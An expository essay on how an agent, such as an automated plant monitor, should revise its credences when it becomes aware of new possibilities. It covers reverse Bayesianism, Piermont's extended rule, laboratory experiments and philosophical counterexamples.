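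Gelman and Shalizi (2010) argue in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that checking and revising models fall outside the Bayesian theory of how evidence confirms hypotheses. If they are right, an AI needs a separate procedure for these tasks, and a designer has to decide when that procedure runs.

### What to believe after an inexplicable observation

*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) models an agent that sometimes has to abandon its whole picture of the world after seeing the results of its actions. The agent's hypotheses are causal models, sets of equations that describe how some variables determine others. One model is true and stays fixed, but chance factors outside the model can vary from one period to the next. In each period the agent sets some variables, observes others and receives a payoff.

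An observation is inexplicable if every model in which the agent has any credence gives it probability 0. To cover such cases, Halpern and colleagues give the agent a conditional probability system. This is a family of credence functions, one for each non-empty set F of models, which describes what the agent would believe on learning that the truth lay in F. It does so even if the agent had given F no credence at all. The functions must fit together. If F″ lies within F′, and F′ within F, then

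μ_F(F″) = μ_F′(F″) × μ_F(F′).

After an observation, the agent discards every model that could not have produced it. If any model it believed in survives, it conditionalizes as usual. Otherwise, it adopts the credences that the system assigns to the remaining models and reweights them by how well each model predicted the observation. For example, a monitor might start with all its credence on leaks and sensor faults, and have a backup function that puts all credence on tampering if both are ruled out. If it then saw the valve open, which neither a leak nor a sensor fault could explain, it would switch to tampering.

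Halpern and colleagues say that these fallback credences are an analyst's description of what the agent will do, and that the agent need not be conscious of them. But a designer must think of tampering before writing them, as with Fagin and Halpern's lists of sentences.

### Actions that never produce a surprise

The paper's main idea is the steady state, in which the agent's best action, given its beliefs, produces observations that leave those beliefs unchanged, so the agent never has a reason to act differently. Two stories show how much depends on which action the agent happens to prefer.

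In one example, a tribe performs a ritual before every dawn, convinced that the sun will not rise otherwise. In the other, the governor of a colonial Indian city offers a bounty for dead cobras and overlooks the possibility that people will breed them. Halpern and colleagues measure the cobra population on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Action | Payoff the agent expects | What the agent expects to see | What would happen |
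|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the ritual | 9 | Sunrise | Sunrise |
| Skip the ritual | 0 | No sunrise | Sunrise |
| Pay the bounty | −1 | Cobras at 0 | Cobras at 2 |
| Pay no bounty | −2 | Cobras at 1 | Cobras at 1 |

The tribe performs the ritual, sees the sun rise, and keeps both its belief and its behavior. Skipping the ritual one morning would refute its model, but the tribe never skips it because its model predicts disaster if it does. The governor offers the bounty, and the cobras multiply. His model cannot explain the resulting payoff of −5, so he revises his beliefs and withdraws the bounty. He was no more open-minded than the tribe, since both were certain of a false model. He learned only because his false model led him to take the one action that could expose it.

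An AI can easily end up like the tribe. Suppose the monitor restarts the sensor at every alarm, and the alarm stops within ten minutes. The monitor thinks this confirms a sensor fault, but the intruder closes the valve after a few minutes, so the alarm would have stopped anyway. No predictive check on these data would fail, because the monitor's predictions are correct. The monitor could discover its mistake only through an inspection or by waiting without restarting the sensor.

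Halpern and colleagues prove that revision eventually ends if chance plays no part and the true model is somewhere in the conditional probability system, even if it initially has no credence. In that case every change of belief eliminates at least one model, and there are only finitely many. But the agent may stop revising in a state like the tribe's.

When outcomes involve chance, an agent can go on revising its beliefs forever. In one example, an agent repeatedly chooses between right and left and considers two models. In the first, right wins 75 percent of the time and left wins 50 percent. In the second, those figures are reversed. Both actually win 50 percent of the time. If the agent keeps choosing right, it wins half the time, as the second model predicts, so it comes to believe that model and switches to left. Left also wins half the time, which supports the first model, so the agent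 switches back. It never sees a result that its models can't explain, because both allow any single win or loss.

A predictive check would catch this. After 200 rounds on each side, both models predict about 250 total wins, but the agent will have about 200, which is more than five standard deviations too few. So an agent that waits for an observation that both models rule out can miss a gap that is obvious from its whole record.

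Economists had already encountered the problem of self-confirming data. Liang describes the Berk-Nash equilibrium, which Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced in 2016. In this equilibrium, an agent believes the hypothesis closest to the data that its own actions generate, and acts as well as it can given that belief. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019), Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto note that Berk's result establishes what such an agent will believe if its behavior settles, but not whether its behavior will settle.

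Halpern and colleagues also consider an agent that suspects its models are incomplete. It gives each action a a probability ξ(a) of producing something inexplicable, and it puts a value v* on such a discovery. The value of an action becomes

ξ(a) × v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × (expected value if nothing inexplicable happens).

The agent revises ξ as it gains experience, and a steady state now also requires ξ to stop changing.

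Suppose restarting the sensor is worth 9 to the monitor and has no chance of a surprise, while waiting has a 0.2 chance of a surprise and is worth 5 if none occurs. If a surprise is worth v* = 30, waiting is worth 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10, and the monitor waits. If v* is 20, waiting is worth 8, and the monitor keeps restarting the sensor. As Halpern and colleagues observe, the agent is drawn to the unknown only when its familiar options are poor. A monitor that seems to be doing well will therefore explore least, even if it is doing well for the wrong reasons.

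The model does not determine ξ or v*. An agent that expects unforeseen discoveries to be bad will give v* a low value and avoid the actions that could correct that value. Caution can therefore keep the agent ignorant, even though it seemed sensible when the monitor was deciding whether to flush a pipe. One remedy is to have someone else make the discoveries, for example an engineer who inspects the plant at random times, whatever the monitor believes.

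### Noise that looks like a gap

An agent that looks for surprises will find some that are due to chance. *Prior-Posterior Derived-Predictive Consistency Checks for Post-Estimation Calculated Quantities of Interest (QOI-Check)* (2024) quotes a standard textbook's warning that a discrepancy may be due to "model misfit or chance". If a monitor with a complete list of hypotheses runs 20 checks a week, each with a one-in-20 chance of failing by luck, it will have about one false alarm a week. Tightening the threshold to one in 1,000 reduces that to about one a year.

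Real gaps take longer to find with the stricter threshold. If the monitor assumes a leak while the intruder is making two thirds of the readings low, the shortfall in low readings will typically reach the one-in-20 threshold after about 35 readings and the one-in-1,000 threshold after nearly 100. With hourly readings, the stricter threshold delays detection by more than two days.

The usual form of the check is biased in the other direction. It fits and tests the model on the same data, so the model has already adapted to whatever is odd in that data. *QOI-Check* reports that the resulting probabilities bunch around 0.5. Extreme results are therefore rarer than they should be, so the check raises fewer false alarms but misses more gaps.

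New readings help with both problems. If a check raises false alarms one time in 20, a second, independent check will repeat a false alarm only one time in 20, whereas a real gap will keep producing failures. An agent that invents a hypothesis for each odd batch of readings without first checking new readings will fill its list with explanations of noise.

A model can also fail a check because one of its numbers is slightly off, even when no possibility is missing. Suppose there really is a leak, but it makes readings low with probability 0.79 instead of the 0.80 the model assumes. After about two years of hourly readings, the model will typically fail even the one-in-1,000 check. Hardly any model is exactly right, so an agent with enough data will find fault with nearly all of them. *Bayesian Workflow* recommends "severe tests", checks that are likely to fail if the model would mislead us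 about the questions we care about most. An error of 0.01 in the rate of low readings would not change what the monitor does about a leak, but a difference in that rate between day and night might, because it would be a reason to send someone to look at the valves.

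## Should the old credences keep their proportions?

Before the engineer mentioned tampering, the monitor gave a sensor fault 0.6 and a leak 0.4, and at least one of these must fall to make room for the newcomer. The answer that economists and philosophers discuss most is that both should shrink by the same factor. If the monitor gives tampering 0.10, it has 0.90 left, which it divides as before:

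P(sensor fault) = 0.90 × 0.6 = 0.54

P(leak) = 0.90 × 0.4 = 0.36

A sensor fault was one and a half times as probable as a leak, and it still is. In general, for any two old possibilities E and F,

new P(E) / new P(F) = old P(E) / old P(F).

This rule is called reverse Bayesianism, and Karni and Vierø (2013) derived it from assumptions about rational choice. It adds possibilities and scales the old ones down in proportion. Conditionalization undoes this when it removes the added possibilities, because it scales the rest back up in proportion. If the monitor later learns that nobody tampered with anything, it conditionalizes and gets 0.54 / 0.90 = 0.6 for a sensor fault and 0.36 / 0.90 = 0.4 for a leak. The rule is attractive because adding a possibility and later ruling it out leaves the monitor with the credences it started with.

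### States built from acts and consequences

In many formal models of unawareness, somebody has to write down the missing possibility in advance. Karni and Vierø instead build their states from the acts an agent thinks it can perform and the consequences it thinks those acts can have. A state assigns one consequence to every act, so the number of states is the number of consequences raised to the power of the number of acts.

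Suppose the monitor can restart the sensor or patch the pipe, and after either act the alarm stops or continues. Two acts and two consequences give 2² = 4 states. In one, only restarting would stop the alarm, as with a sensor fault. In another, only patching would stop it, as with a leak. In the other two, both acts would work or neither would. The monitor can conceive of these last two states but gives them credence 0, because it believes exactly one of its two explanations is true.

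Now the monitor discovers a third consequence, in which the alarm stops and then returns because an intruder keeps opening and closing a valve. This makes 3² = 9 states. The table shows the monitor's credence in each state if it assigns tampering a credence of 0.10.

| Result of restarting the sensor | Patching: alarm stops | Patching: alarm continues | Patching: alarm stops, then returns |
|---|---|---|---|
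| Alarm stops | 0 | 0.54 (sensor fault) | 0 (new state) |
| Alarm continues | 0.36 (leak) | 0 | 0 (new state) |
| Alarm stops, then returns | 0 (new state) | 0 (new state) | 0.10 (tampering, new state) |

The four old states remain and five new ones are added, so this is an expansion. Karni and Vierø's historical example is Columbus, who presumably considered the possibilities of sinking, turning back or reaching India, but not of finding a new continent.

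A new act, by contrast, splits the old states. Suppose that the monitor, still with its original two consequences, realizes that it could also close the supply valve. Three acts and two consequences give 2³ = 8 states. Each old state has split into one in which closing the valve would stop the alarm and one in which it would not. This is a refinement, since every new state lies inside an old one. Karni and Vierø classify the first artificial nuclear chain reaction as a discovery of this sort because it gave people a new way to produce electricity and explosions, which they already knew about.

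In a refinement, the rule applies to the old state as a whole. The credences of the two states that replace "leak" must add up to 0.4, but the rule doesn't determine how to divide that total between them. Karni and Vierø contrast this with a model by David Ahn and Haluk Ergin in which the parts of an event can have a larger total probability than the event had before anyone listed its parts.

In a third kind of discovery, the agent knows the act and the consequence but had thought that the act could not lead to the consequence. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes bred in the bowls and spread yellow fever. In Karni and Vierø's terms, the doctors gave credence 0 to a state they could have described. Reverse Bayesianism, unlike conditionalization, lets the agent raise such a credence by lowering its credences in the other states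 by the same proportion.

Tampering itself could be a discovery of this kind. If the monitor recorded only whether the alarm was sounding at the end of the day, the intruder's work might look like the old state in which neither restarting nor patching helps. The monitor would then raise a credence from 0 instead of adding a state, but would still end up with 0.54 and 0.36.

In a 2018 comment on the theory, Christopher Chambers and Takashi Hayashi criticized the structure of these state spaces more than the rule about proportions. One awkward feature is that each state specifies what would happen both after restarting and after patching. If the monitor restarts the sensor and the alarm stops, nobody finds out what patching would have done, so it may be impossible to settle a bet on which state was true. The rule about proportions doesn't depend on this way of building states, and an agent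 can apply it to any list of mutually exclusive possibilities.

### Why consistent choices keep the ratio

The derivation starts from an agent's preferences among acts, including bets. Karni and Vierø's first five axioms are those of ordinary expected utility theory, and the agent must satisfy them both before and after the discovery:

- It can rank any two acts, and its rankings never run in a circle.
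- No consequence is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.
- If the agent prefers one act to another, it still does when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third act.
- Improving what an act yields in some event with positive credence makes the act better.
- The agent is not indifferent between all acts.

An agent that satisfies these axioms chooses as if it had one definite set of credences and maximized expected utility. But they don't connect the credences it has before a discovery with the ones it has afterward. Three more axioms do this:

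- **Invariant risk preferences:** the agent ranks lotteries with known odds over the old consequences just as it did before.
- **Awareness consistency:** if two acts yield the same in all the new states, the agent ranks them as it ranked their old versions.
- **Projection consistency:** when a new act splits the old states, the agent ranks bets on the split states as it ranked the corresponding bets on the originals.

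Invariant risk preferences means that a discovery leaves the agent's tastes unchanged. Adam Dominiak and Gerelt Tserenjigmid later showed that Karni and Vierø had not needed this axiom. Most of the work is done by awareness consistency, as a pair of bets shows. One pays 4 units of utility if there is a sensor fault, the other pays 6 if there is a leak, and neither pays anything otherwise. At first the monitor is indifferent between them, since 0.6 × 4 = 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. Neither bet pays if there has been tampering, so by awareness consistency the monitor must still be indifferent after the engineer's remark:

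new P(sensor fault) × 4 = new P(leak) × 6, hence new P(sensor fault) / new P(leak) = 6/4 = 3/2.

Karni and Vierø compare this axiom to Savage's sure-thing principle, by which an agent should ignore circumstances in which its options have the same result. The two bets have the same result under tampering, so merely adding tampering to the list is no reason to prefer one to the other. But the discovery of tampering might also change the monitor's view of sensor faults and leaks, where the bets differ. In Halpern and Piermont's model, the monitor took the engineer's remark as evidence of a leak because it associated gaps in its list with old, leaky pipes. It violated awareness consistency without making any obvious mistake. The axiom is compelling for discoveries that provide no evidence about the old possibilities, but the theorem provides no way to identify those discoveries.

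The philosopher Richard Bradley defends a very similar rule, rigid extension, in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017). Its guiding idea is that an agent should keep as much of its old opinion as it can. For any proposition A that the agent already had in mind,

new P(A | one of the old possibilities is true) = old P(A).

The condition matters because "there is no leak" now covers tampering as well as a sensor fault, so the credence in it has risen from 0.6 to 0.54 + 0.10 = 0.64. This changes the ratio between "there is a leak" and "there is no leak" from 0.4 / 0.6 to 0.36 / 0.64, although the monitor followed the rule. Bradley's formula avoids the confusion because it compares credences given that one of the old possibilities is true. On that condition, the new credence in "there is no leak" is 0.54 / 0.90 = 0.6, as before.

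Neither version of the rule determines the 0.10 credence in tampering. A monitor could instead give tampering 0.01, leaving 0.594 and 0.396 for the other two, or 0.50, leaving 0.30 and 0.20, and still satisfy every axiom. Karni and Vierø concede that this may look like a serious limitation, but they reply that Bayesians are no better off. Conditionalization doesn't determine an agent's priors either, and Savage's theory infers them from the agent's preferences. An observer could find the credence in tampering the same way, by offering the monitor bets once it knew of the possibility.

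This reply is fair, but it helps an observer more than it helps the monitor, which must choose a number before it can have such preferences. A Bayesian with a complete list also has to choose only once, while an agent whose list keeps growing needs a new number from outside the theory at every discovery.

### Discoveries that rule something out

In the original theory, every state with positive credence before a discovery keeps some credence afterward. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020) drops this assumption, because a discovery can also rule out a state that seemed possible. Its example is an injured athlete who is deciding whether to take a painkiller. He is certain that without the drug he will be ready to compete next year but not next month. He thinks the drug would give him a 50 percent chance of being ready next month, and that otherwise he would be ready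 next year. He then discovers that the drug is highly addictive. This adds a consequence he had never considered, that he may never compete again. It also rules out the state in which the drug gets him ready next month, since he would need time for rehabilitation.

The revised axiom applies only to acts that differ solely in states with positive credence both before and after the discovery, so the ratio rule holds among those states. Suppose the monitor's credences are 0.6 in a sensor fault, 0.3 in a leak at a joint and 0.1 in a leak in the main. An inspection then reveals signs of tampering and shows that the sensor works. If the monitor gives tampering 0.20, it must divide the other 0.80 between the two leaks in their old ratio of three to one, so a leak at a joint gets 0.60 and a leak in the main gets 0.20. Only one of the athlete's two original states keeps positive credence, so he has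 no ratio to preserve and may divide his credence between that state and the new one as he likes.

An agent could get the same result in two steps, first adding the new possibility and then conditionalizing on what the discovery rules out. Splitting the update matters if the agent has to act between the steps. An athlete who has realized that the drug might end his career, but has not yet realized that it can't get him ready by next month, may still decide to take it.

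Evidence often changes the odds between two hypotheses without refuting either, as the reading from the monitor's second gauge did. So Karni and colleagues don't give a good reason for keeping the other ratios when they argue that evidence can refute or support a hypothesis but never establish it.

Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, has a better way to deal with such cases. It applies when an agent learns something that it could not have expressed before, and it has two steps:

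1. The agent divides its old possibilities more finely, so that it can express the evidence. Each old possibility keeps its total credence.
2. The agent conditionalizes on the evidence.

Piermont's example is a patient who may have disease A, B or C, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. His doctor tells him that C has recently turned out to have two variants, C1 and C2, and that his tests rule out C2. If the patient splits C's probability equally between the variants, each gets 1/8. Ruling out C2 leaves a total of 7/8, so his new credences are 4/7 in A, 2/7 in B and 1/7 in C1. A is still twice as probable as B, but it is now four times as probable as C, up from twice.

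Under extended Bayesianism, if the evidence excludes no part of either of two old possibilities, the ratio of their credences stays the same. If it excludes part of just one, that one's credence cannot rise relative to the other's. If it excludes part of both, the ratio may rise or fall. Piermont proves that this rule reduces to ordinary conditionalization when the agent's awareness doesn't grow.

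How strongly the extended rule constrains the new credences depends on the evidence. Suppose the monitor has never considered the weather, and it learns that there was a hard frost last night. A leak and a sensor fault are each possible with or without frost, so the evidence excludes part of each. The monitor might divide its 0.4 for a leak into 0.30 with frost and 0.10 without, and its 0.6 for a sensor fault into 0.10 with frost and 0.50 without. On learning of the frost, its credence in a leak would rise to 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. But the rule would also allow it to put 0.04 on a leak with frost and 0.36 on a sensor fault with frost, and then its credence in a leak would fall to 0.10. When the evidence excludes part of every old possibility, the rule requires only that whatever had credence 0 keeps it.

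Piermont regards this freedom as a virtue, because evidence unrelated to anything the agent had in mind can reasonably change its whole view. A designer may disagree, because the monitor needs estimates of how often frost bursts pipes and how often it breaks sensors, and neither Piermont's rule nor Karni and Vierø's can provide them.

### Do people keep the proportions?

In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2022) tested the rule in the laboratory. In their first experiment, 344 participants watched 20 draws from an urn with 24 balls worth 80 tokens and 36 worth 190. The participants didn't know these numbers. They estimated the probability of each prize, under a payment scheme that rewarded honest answers. The experimenters then brought out a second urn with 15 balls, each worth either 15 tokens or 375, depending on the group. They drew a ball to show that this urn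 held a new prize, then emptied it into the first. The true probabilities of the two original prizes fell from 0.40 and 0.60 to 0.32 and 0.48, but their ratio stayed at two to three.

The experimenters told some groups that the urn contained "two and only two prizes", so a new prize came as a surprise. They warned the other groups that new balls might be added. The table shows how far the average ratio moved in each group. The p-value, adjusted for the number of tests, is the probability of a deviation at least as large if people followed the rule on average. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if the average change is zero than if it is not.

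| Group | Participants | Size of average change in ratio | p-value | Bayes factor | Kept the ratio exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning, low new prize | 75 | 0.007 | 1.000 | 14.76 | 23 |
| No warning, high new prize | 75 | 0.039 | 1.000 | 6.57 | 12 |
| Warning, low new prize | 93 | 0.016 | 1.000 | 9.72 | 23 |
| Warning, high new prize | 100 | 0.007 | 0.043 | 16.35 | 10 |

The averages fit the rule well. Participants lowered their estimates for the original prizes by about 0.08 to 0.14, so they were not just repeating their first answers. In the group with a warning and a high new prize, 61 people moved the ratio one way and 29 the other, a statistically significant difference, but most of these changes were very small. Only about a fifth of all participants kept the ratio exactly constant. Reverse Bayesianism therefore describes the average response in this experiment better than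 it describes most individual responses.

Before the second urn appeared, 327 of the 344 participants gave the two known prizes probabilities that added up to exactly 1, which left no credence for anything else. They included 182 of the 193 participants who had received the warning, though these participants may have thought the question concerned only the balls already in the urn.

Becker and colleagues planned to recruit 300 participants for the second experiment, but the pandemic limited them to 174. Each participant drew 30 marbles, with replacement, from each of four virtual urns. After every draw, they estimated how many marbles the urn held of each color seen so far and how many of colors not yet seen. Becker and colleagues made nine comparisons of ratios just before and just after a new color appeared, and none showed a significant change after correction for multiple tests. In two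 of the nine, however, the Bayes factor was too low to give much support to the rule. Many participants also left their estimates unchanged, perhaps because a button let them re-enter their previous answers. In the second task, 75 of 169 participants kept the ratio constant, but 46 of those had not changed any of their estimates.

People were less consistent about the unknown colors. When a new color appeared, their estimates for it and for the colors still unseen added up to more than they had just reserved for all unseen colors. Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2023) call this an unpacking bias in *Reverse Bayesianism*, a later presentation of the results. It resembles Ahn and Ergin's model, in which the parts of an event can add up to more than the whole. About a third of participants still expected an unseen color after their last draw.

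These experiments test the rule where it is easiest to defend. Adding new balls to an urn doesn't change the old ones, so anyone who understands the setup has a reason to keep the ratio. But a person who gave the matter no thought might keep it too. Becker (2023) acknowledges in *Elicitation of beliefs in light of decision environment changes*, the registration of a follow-up experiment, that following the rule is indistinguishable from finding no effect. The follow-up had 241 participants, who drew 40 marbles from each of three urns. They knew that the mix of colors might change after the 30th draw in the first task, the 20th in the second and the 10th in the third. One group also knew that any new mix would have five equally common colors.

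*Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025), the published article, appears to draw on this follow-up. It found that people keep the ratios when the new world contains parts of the old one, but eventually replace their old model when the whole regime may have changed. So people don't preserve ratios just out of habit.

The monitor's situation is more like discovering a new cause for a familiar effect than discovering a new ball in an urn. Fuchs, Tešić and Hahn (2024), in *Testing the Maximum Entropy Approach to Awareness Growth in Bayesian Epistemology*, gave people four stories with two possible causes each. In one, the lawn is wet in the morning, probably because it rained, and then it turns out that a neighbor has a sprinkler that occasionally turns itself on. This is a refinement, because with or without rain, the sprinkler may or may not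 have run.

Fuchs and colleagues wanted to test a different rule, maximum entropy, under which an agent adopts the most even credences that fit its information. In their worked example, the probability of rain is 0.15, and the lawn gets wet with probability 0.99 if it rains and 0.05 if it doesn't. Given a wet lawn, the probability of rain is therefore about 0.78. By their calculation, this probability should stay the same when the agent hears that the sprinkler exists and fall to about 0.19 when the agent hears that the sprinkler ran. Reverse Bayesianism also requires the credence in rain to stay the same when the agent merely becomes aware of the sprinkler.

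In the first experiment, 237 people answered questions online. Some heard about both causes at the start and others heard about the second only after judging the first, but this made no significant difference to their answers. One group also judged the probability of rain after hearing about the sprinkler but before hearing whether it had run. Their estimates were lower than before they knew about the sprinkler, though the drop could have been chance (p = 0.16). In a second experiment, with 288 people, the drop was significant (p = 0.003). The other main statistics for the second experiment are almost identical to those for the first, and one figure reflects 237 participants instead of 288. This looks like a copying error, so the evidence that the order of information makes no difference comes mainly from the first experiment.

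The drop departs from reverse Bayesianism, but it may not be a mistake. The participants learned not only that a sprinkler existed but also that the lawn was often wet after it ran, so they had reason to think a lawn was more likely to get wet without rain than they had assumed. If someone raises the probability of a wet lawn without rain from 0.05 to 0.10, the probability of rain given a wet lawn falls from 0.78 to 0.64, even though nobody has said that the sprinkler was on.

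## When does keeping the proportions go wrong?

Some people thought rain was less likely after they heard about a neighbor's sprinkler. They broke the ratio rule, perhaps for a good reason. Philosophers have described other cases in which a sensible person would break it, either because the rule leaves the new possibility with no credence or because the new possibility changes how likely the old ones are relative to each other.

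### A second tenant and a second kind of tails

Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, imagines a guest staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord. Someone is singing in the shower. The guest can think of only two candidates, Bob and the landlord, and gives each a credence of 1/2. Bob is a tenant and the landlord is not, so the guest also gives 1/2 to "the singer is a tenant". Then it occurs to the guest that another tenant might live there.

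Suppose the guest keeps the ratio between any two propositions that were in mind before:

1. "Tenant" and "Bob" had equal credences, so their credences must still be equal.
2. A singing tenant is now either Bob or the other tenant, so P(tenant) = P(Bob) + P(other).
3. Hence P(other) = 0.

The guest has thought of another tenant but must be certain that the singer is somebody else.

The rule gives the same result even if it compares only propositions that exclude each other, which rules out comparing "tenant" with "Bob". "Landlord" and "tenant" exclude each other and cover every case, so each keeps probability 1/2. "Landlord" and "Bob" exclude each other and started with equal probabilities, so Bob also gets 1/2, which again leaves 0 for the other tenant.

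Karni and Vierø's version avoids the problem because it keeps the proportions only among the finest-grained possibilities, and "tenant" is not one of them. The credences in the landlord and Bob might each fall to 0.4, leaving 0.2 for the other tenant. The credence in "tenant" then rises to 0.6, which makes sense now that there may be two tenants.

In an early version of their work, Steele and Stefánsson restricted the rule with a relevance condition, which also allows this result. The ratio between A and B has to stay the same only if the new possibility N is irrelevant to the comparison, and N is irrelevant if at least one of these holds:

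- N excludes both A and B.
- Given N, A and B stand in their old ratio: new P(A | N) / new P(B | N) = old P(A) / old P(B).

If the other tenant is singing, then neither the landlord nor Bob is, so the ratio between the probabilities of "landlord" and "Bob" must stay the same. The ratio between "tenant" and "Bob" may change, because the other tenant's singing would make "tenant" true and "Bob" false.

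Mahtani's second example has the same logical form. Someone is about to see a fair ten-pence coin tossed and believes that the tails side always shows a lion. She gives probability 1/2 each to the coin landing heads, landing tails and landing with the lion showing. Then she learns that some ten-pence coins have Stonehenge on the tails side instead. Landing with Stonehenge showing excludes both heads and the lion, so the relevance condition requires the probabilities of those two to stay equal. If she gives Stonehenge 0.2, heads falls to 0.4, and she now expects a fair coin to favor tails. That is absurd, because the engraving doesn't affect how the coin lands.

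| Case | Old credences | Sensible new credences | Ratio that stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | Landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | Landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 | Landlord to Bob |
| Coin | Heads 0.5, lion 0.5 | Heads 0.5, lion 0.3, Stonehenge 0.2 | Heads to tails |

Both cases have the same old credences and the same logical relations between the propositions. Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on the rule could give the right answer in both. She is right about any restriction that depends only on credences and logic.

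### Where the numbers came from

The monitor can face either problem. Suppose it took its credences of 0.6 and 0.4 from the plant's records. After 40 of the last 100 alarms, the repair crew found a damaged pipe and recorded a leak. After the other 60 they found no damage and recorded a sensor fault, because they knew of no other explanation. An intruder who opens a valve and later closes it leaves no damage either, so any past tampering must be among those 60 alarms. If the monitor thinks intruders caused 10 of them, its new credences should be:

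P(sensor fault) = 0.50, P(leak) = 0.40, P(tampering) = 0.10.

A sensor fault was 1.5 times as probable as a leak and is now only 1.25 times as probable. The ratio rule would instead assign 0.54 to a sensor fault and 0.36 to a leak, which would lower the credence in a leak even though the crew saw 40 damaged pipes.

Now suppose the numbers came from two separate estimates. The manufacturer reports that sensors of this type cause six false alarms a year, and a survey of the pipes predicts four leaks a year. Tampering adds alarms but affects neither estimate, so the ratio should stay at three to two, and the rule's answer of 0.54 and 0.36 is correct.

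In both versions, the monitor started with the same credences, and tampering excluded both old explanations. The relevance condition therefore requires the same ratio in both, which is wrong for the records. The right ratio depends on how the monitor arrived at its credences, which can't be determined from the credences alone.

The same choice arises in a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each effect given its causes. Fuchs and colleagues use one for the sprinkler story. At first the table has a single entry for a wet lawn without rain, 0.05. Adding the sprinkler splits this entry in two, one for nights when the sprinkler runs and one for nights when it doesn't. Their solution keeps the total at 0.05. If the sprinkler runs on one night in 100 and then wets the lawn with probability 0.765, the entry for dry nights without the sprinkler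 has to fall to about 0.043:

0.01 × 0.765 + 0.99 × 0.043 ≈ 0.05.

The probability of rain given a wet lawn stays at 0.78. This is right if the 0.05 came from counting wet lawns after dry nights, because that count already included lawns the sprinkler had wet. But someone who estimated 0.05 by thinking only about dew should raise it to account for the sprinkler, which lowers the probability of rain. The network shows which entry to check, but not whether that entry already includes the sprinkler.

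Mahtani thinks the missing information lies in attitudes people hold unconsciously. A guest on a first visit to what looks like communal housing would be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant, but a close friend who has stayed in the flat many times would be astonished. If neither had any prior attitude toward the possibility, nothing would explain the difference. On her view, a person may have had a credence in another tenant all along, and can then reach new credences by conditionalizing on whatever brought the tenant to mind. She exempts radically new concepts and only sketches how the account would work.

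If the monitor contains a language model, that model may be able to estimate how often saboteurs leave pipes undamaged, even though the diagnostic module has no entry for sabotage. A module that stores only the credences 0.6 and 0.4 can't recover this information, so its designer should also store the counts and assumptions behind them.

### When the newcomer is evidence about the old possibilities

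Steele and Stefánsson describe a man whose partner says she has to work late. That evening he sees her enter his best friend's house, and he becomes convinced the two are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which had not occurred to him. He then lowers the probability of an affair relative to that of an ordinary warm friendship.

Suppose his credences were 0.8 in an affair and 0.2 in a warm friendship, and he now gives 0.5 to the party. He could split the remaining 0.5 in the same proportions, with 0.4 for an affair and 0.1 for warm friends who are not planning a party. But people who plan a party together are presumably warm friends too, so his total credence in a warm friendship is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. He used to consider an affair four times as probable as a warm friendship, and now he considers it only two thirds as probable.

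Steele and Stefánsson present this as a case of expansion, and it refutes the rule for propositions such as "they are warm friends". It does less damage to the rule for the finest-grained possibilities, because their credences, now 0.4 and 0.1, are still in a ratio of four to one. If the man learned that there was no party, his credence in an affair would return to 0.8. The example therefore doesn't refute Bradley's rigid extension, which keeps credences unchanged conditional on one of the old possibilities being true.

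It does not survive Steele and Stefánsson's example of refinement. A filmgoer wonders whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy, and whether it is in French or German. Then she realizes that the difficulty of the language matters too, because she speaks neither language well. She considers the cinema's owner simple-minded, so she expects easy language, and she associates easy language with thrillers. Suppose she started with 0.5 for each genre, believes that three quarters of films with easy language and a quarter of those with difficult language are thrillers, and is 0.9 confident that the language will be easy. Then

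P(thriller) = 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70.

After a refinement, the old possibilities still cover every case, so Bradley's formula requires each old credence to stay the same. By that formula, the filmgoer should have kept her credence at 0.5, but her reasoning for changing it seems sound.

One objection is that she has merely corrected a careless judgment, since she already knew what the owner was like and should have expected a simple film from the start. Steele and Stefánsson answer that she had not thought of language as one way a film can be simple. She had most of what she needed to make the inference, but the new distinction supplied a missing step.

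Romanovskiy adds a case in which the new distinction reveals a mistake in the agent's measurements. Jill, a game-show contestant, has to say in which historical period Offa of Mercia ruled. She has no idea, so she gives each period a credence in proportion to its length. She thinks the Middle Ages lasted from 750 to 1400, so out of a total of 2,000 years she gives them 650 / 2,000 = 0.325. A friend then mentions that historians distinguish the early, high and late Middle Ages. Jill infers that the Middle Ages must have begun earlier than she thought, perhaps in 500, and raises her credence to 900 / 2,000 = 0.45. Her credence in the modern period stays at 0.10, so the ratio of medieval to modern rises from 3.25 to 4.5.

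In his other case, Jill has to name the century of the Treaty of Rapallo and gives four centuries 0.25 each. Her friend mentions that the League of Nations was founded in 1920 to promote cooperation. Jill divides the twentieth century at 1920, reasons that treaties became more common afterward, and raises her credence in that century. This is a weaker counterexample because the friend tells her a fact as well as suggesting a distinction. But it shows a second way a discovery can matter, since Jill gives up her method here instead of keeping it and correcting the lengths, as she did in the first case.

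Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether Bradley's formula can reasonably fail in an expansion. The monitor's repair records suggest that it can. If a guard later confirms that nobody touched the valves, the monitor's credence in a sensor fault should be 0.50 / 0.90, or about 0.56. It should not return to the original 0.60, because intruders may still have caused some of the earlier alarms in the records.

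### Three thirds become four quarters

In these examples, the agent has some reason to think that the new possibility bears on the old ones. Pettigrew argues that complete ignorance can also justify changing the ratios. Someone gives a credence of 1/3 each to their friend Jan being liberal, centrist or conservative. Then they learn that liberals divide into classical liberals and ordoliberals, who want the state to keep markets competitive. They still know nothing about how common any of these views is, so they give each of the four a credence of 1/4. Their credence that Jan is liberal has risen from 1/3 to 1/2, and is now twice their credence that Jan is conservative.

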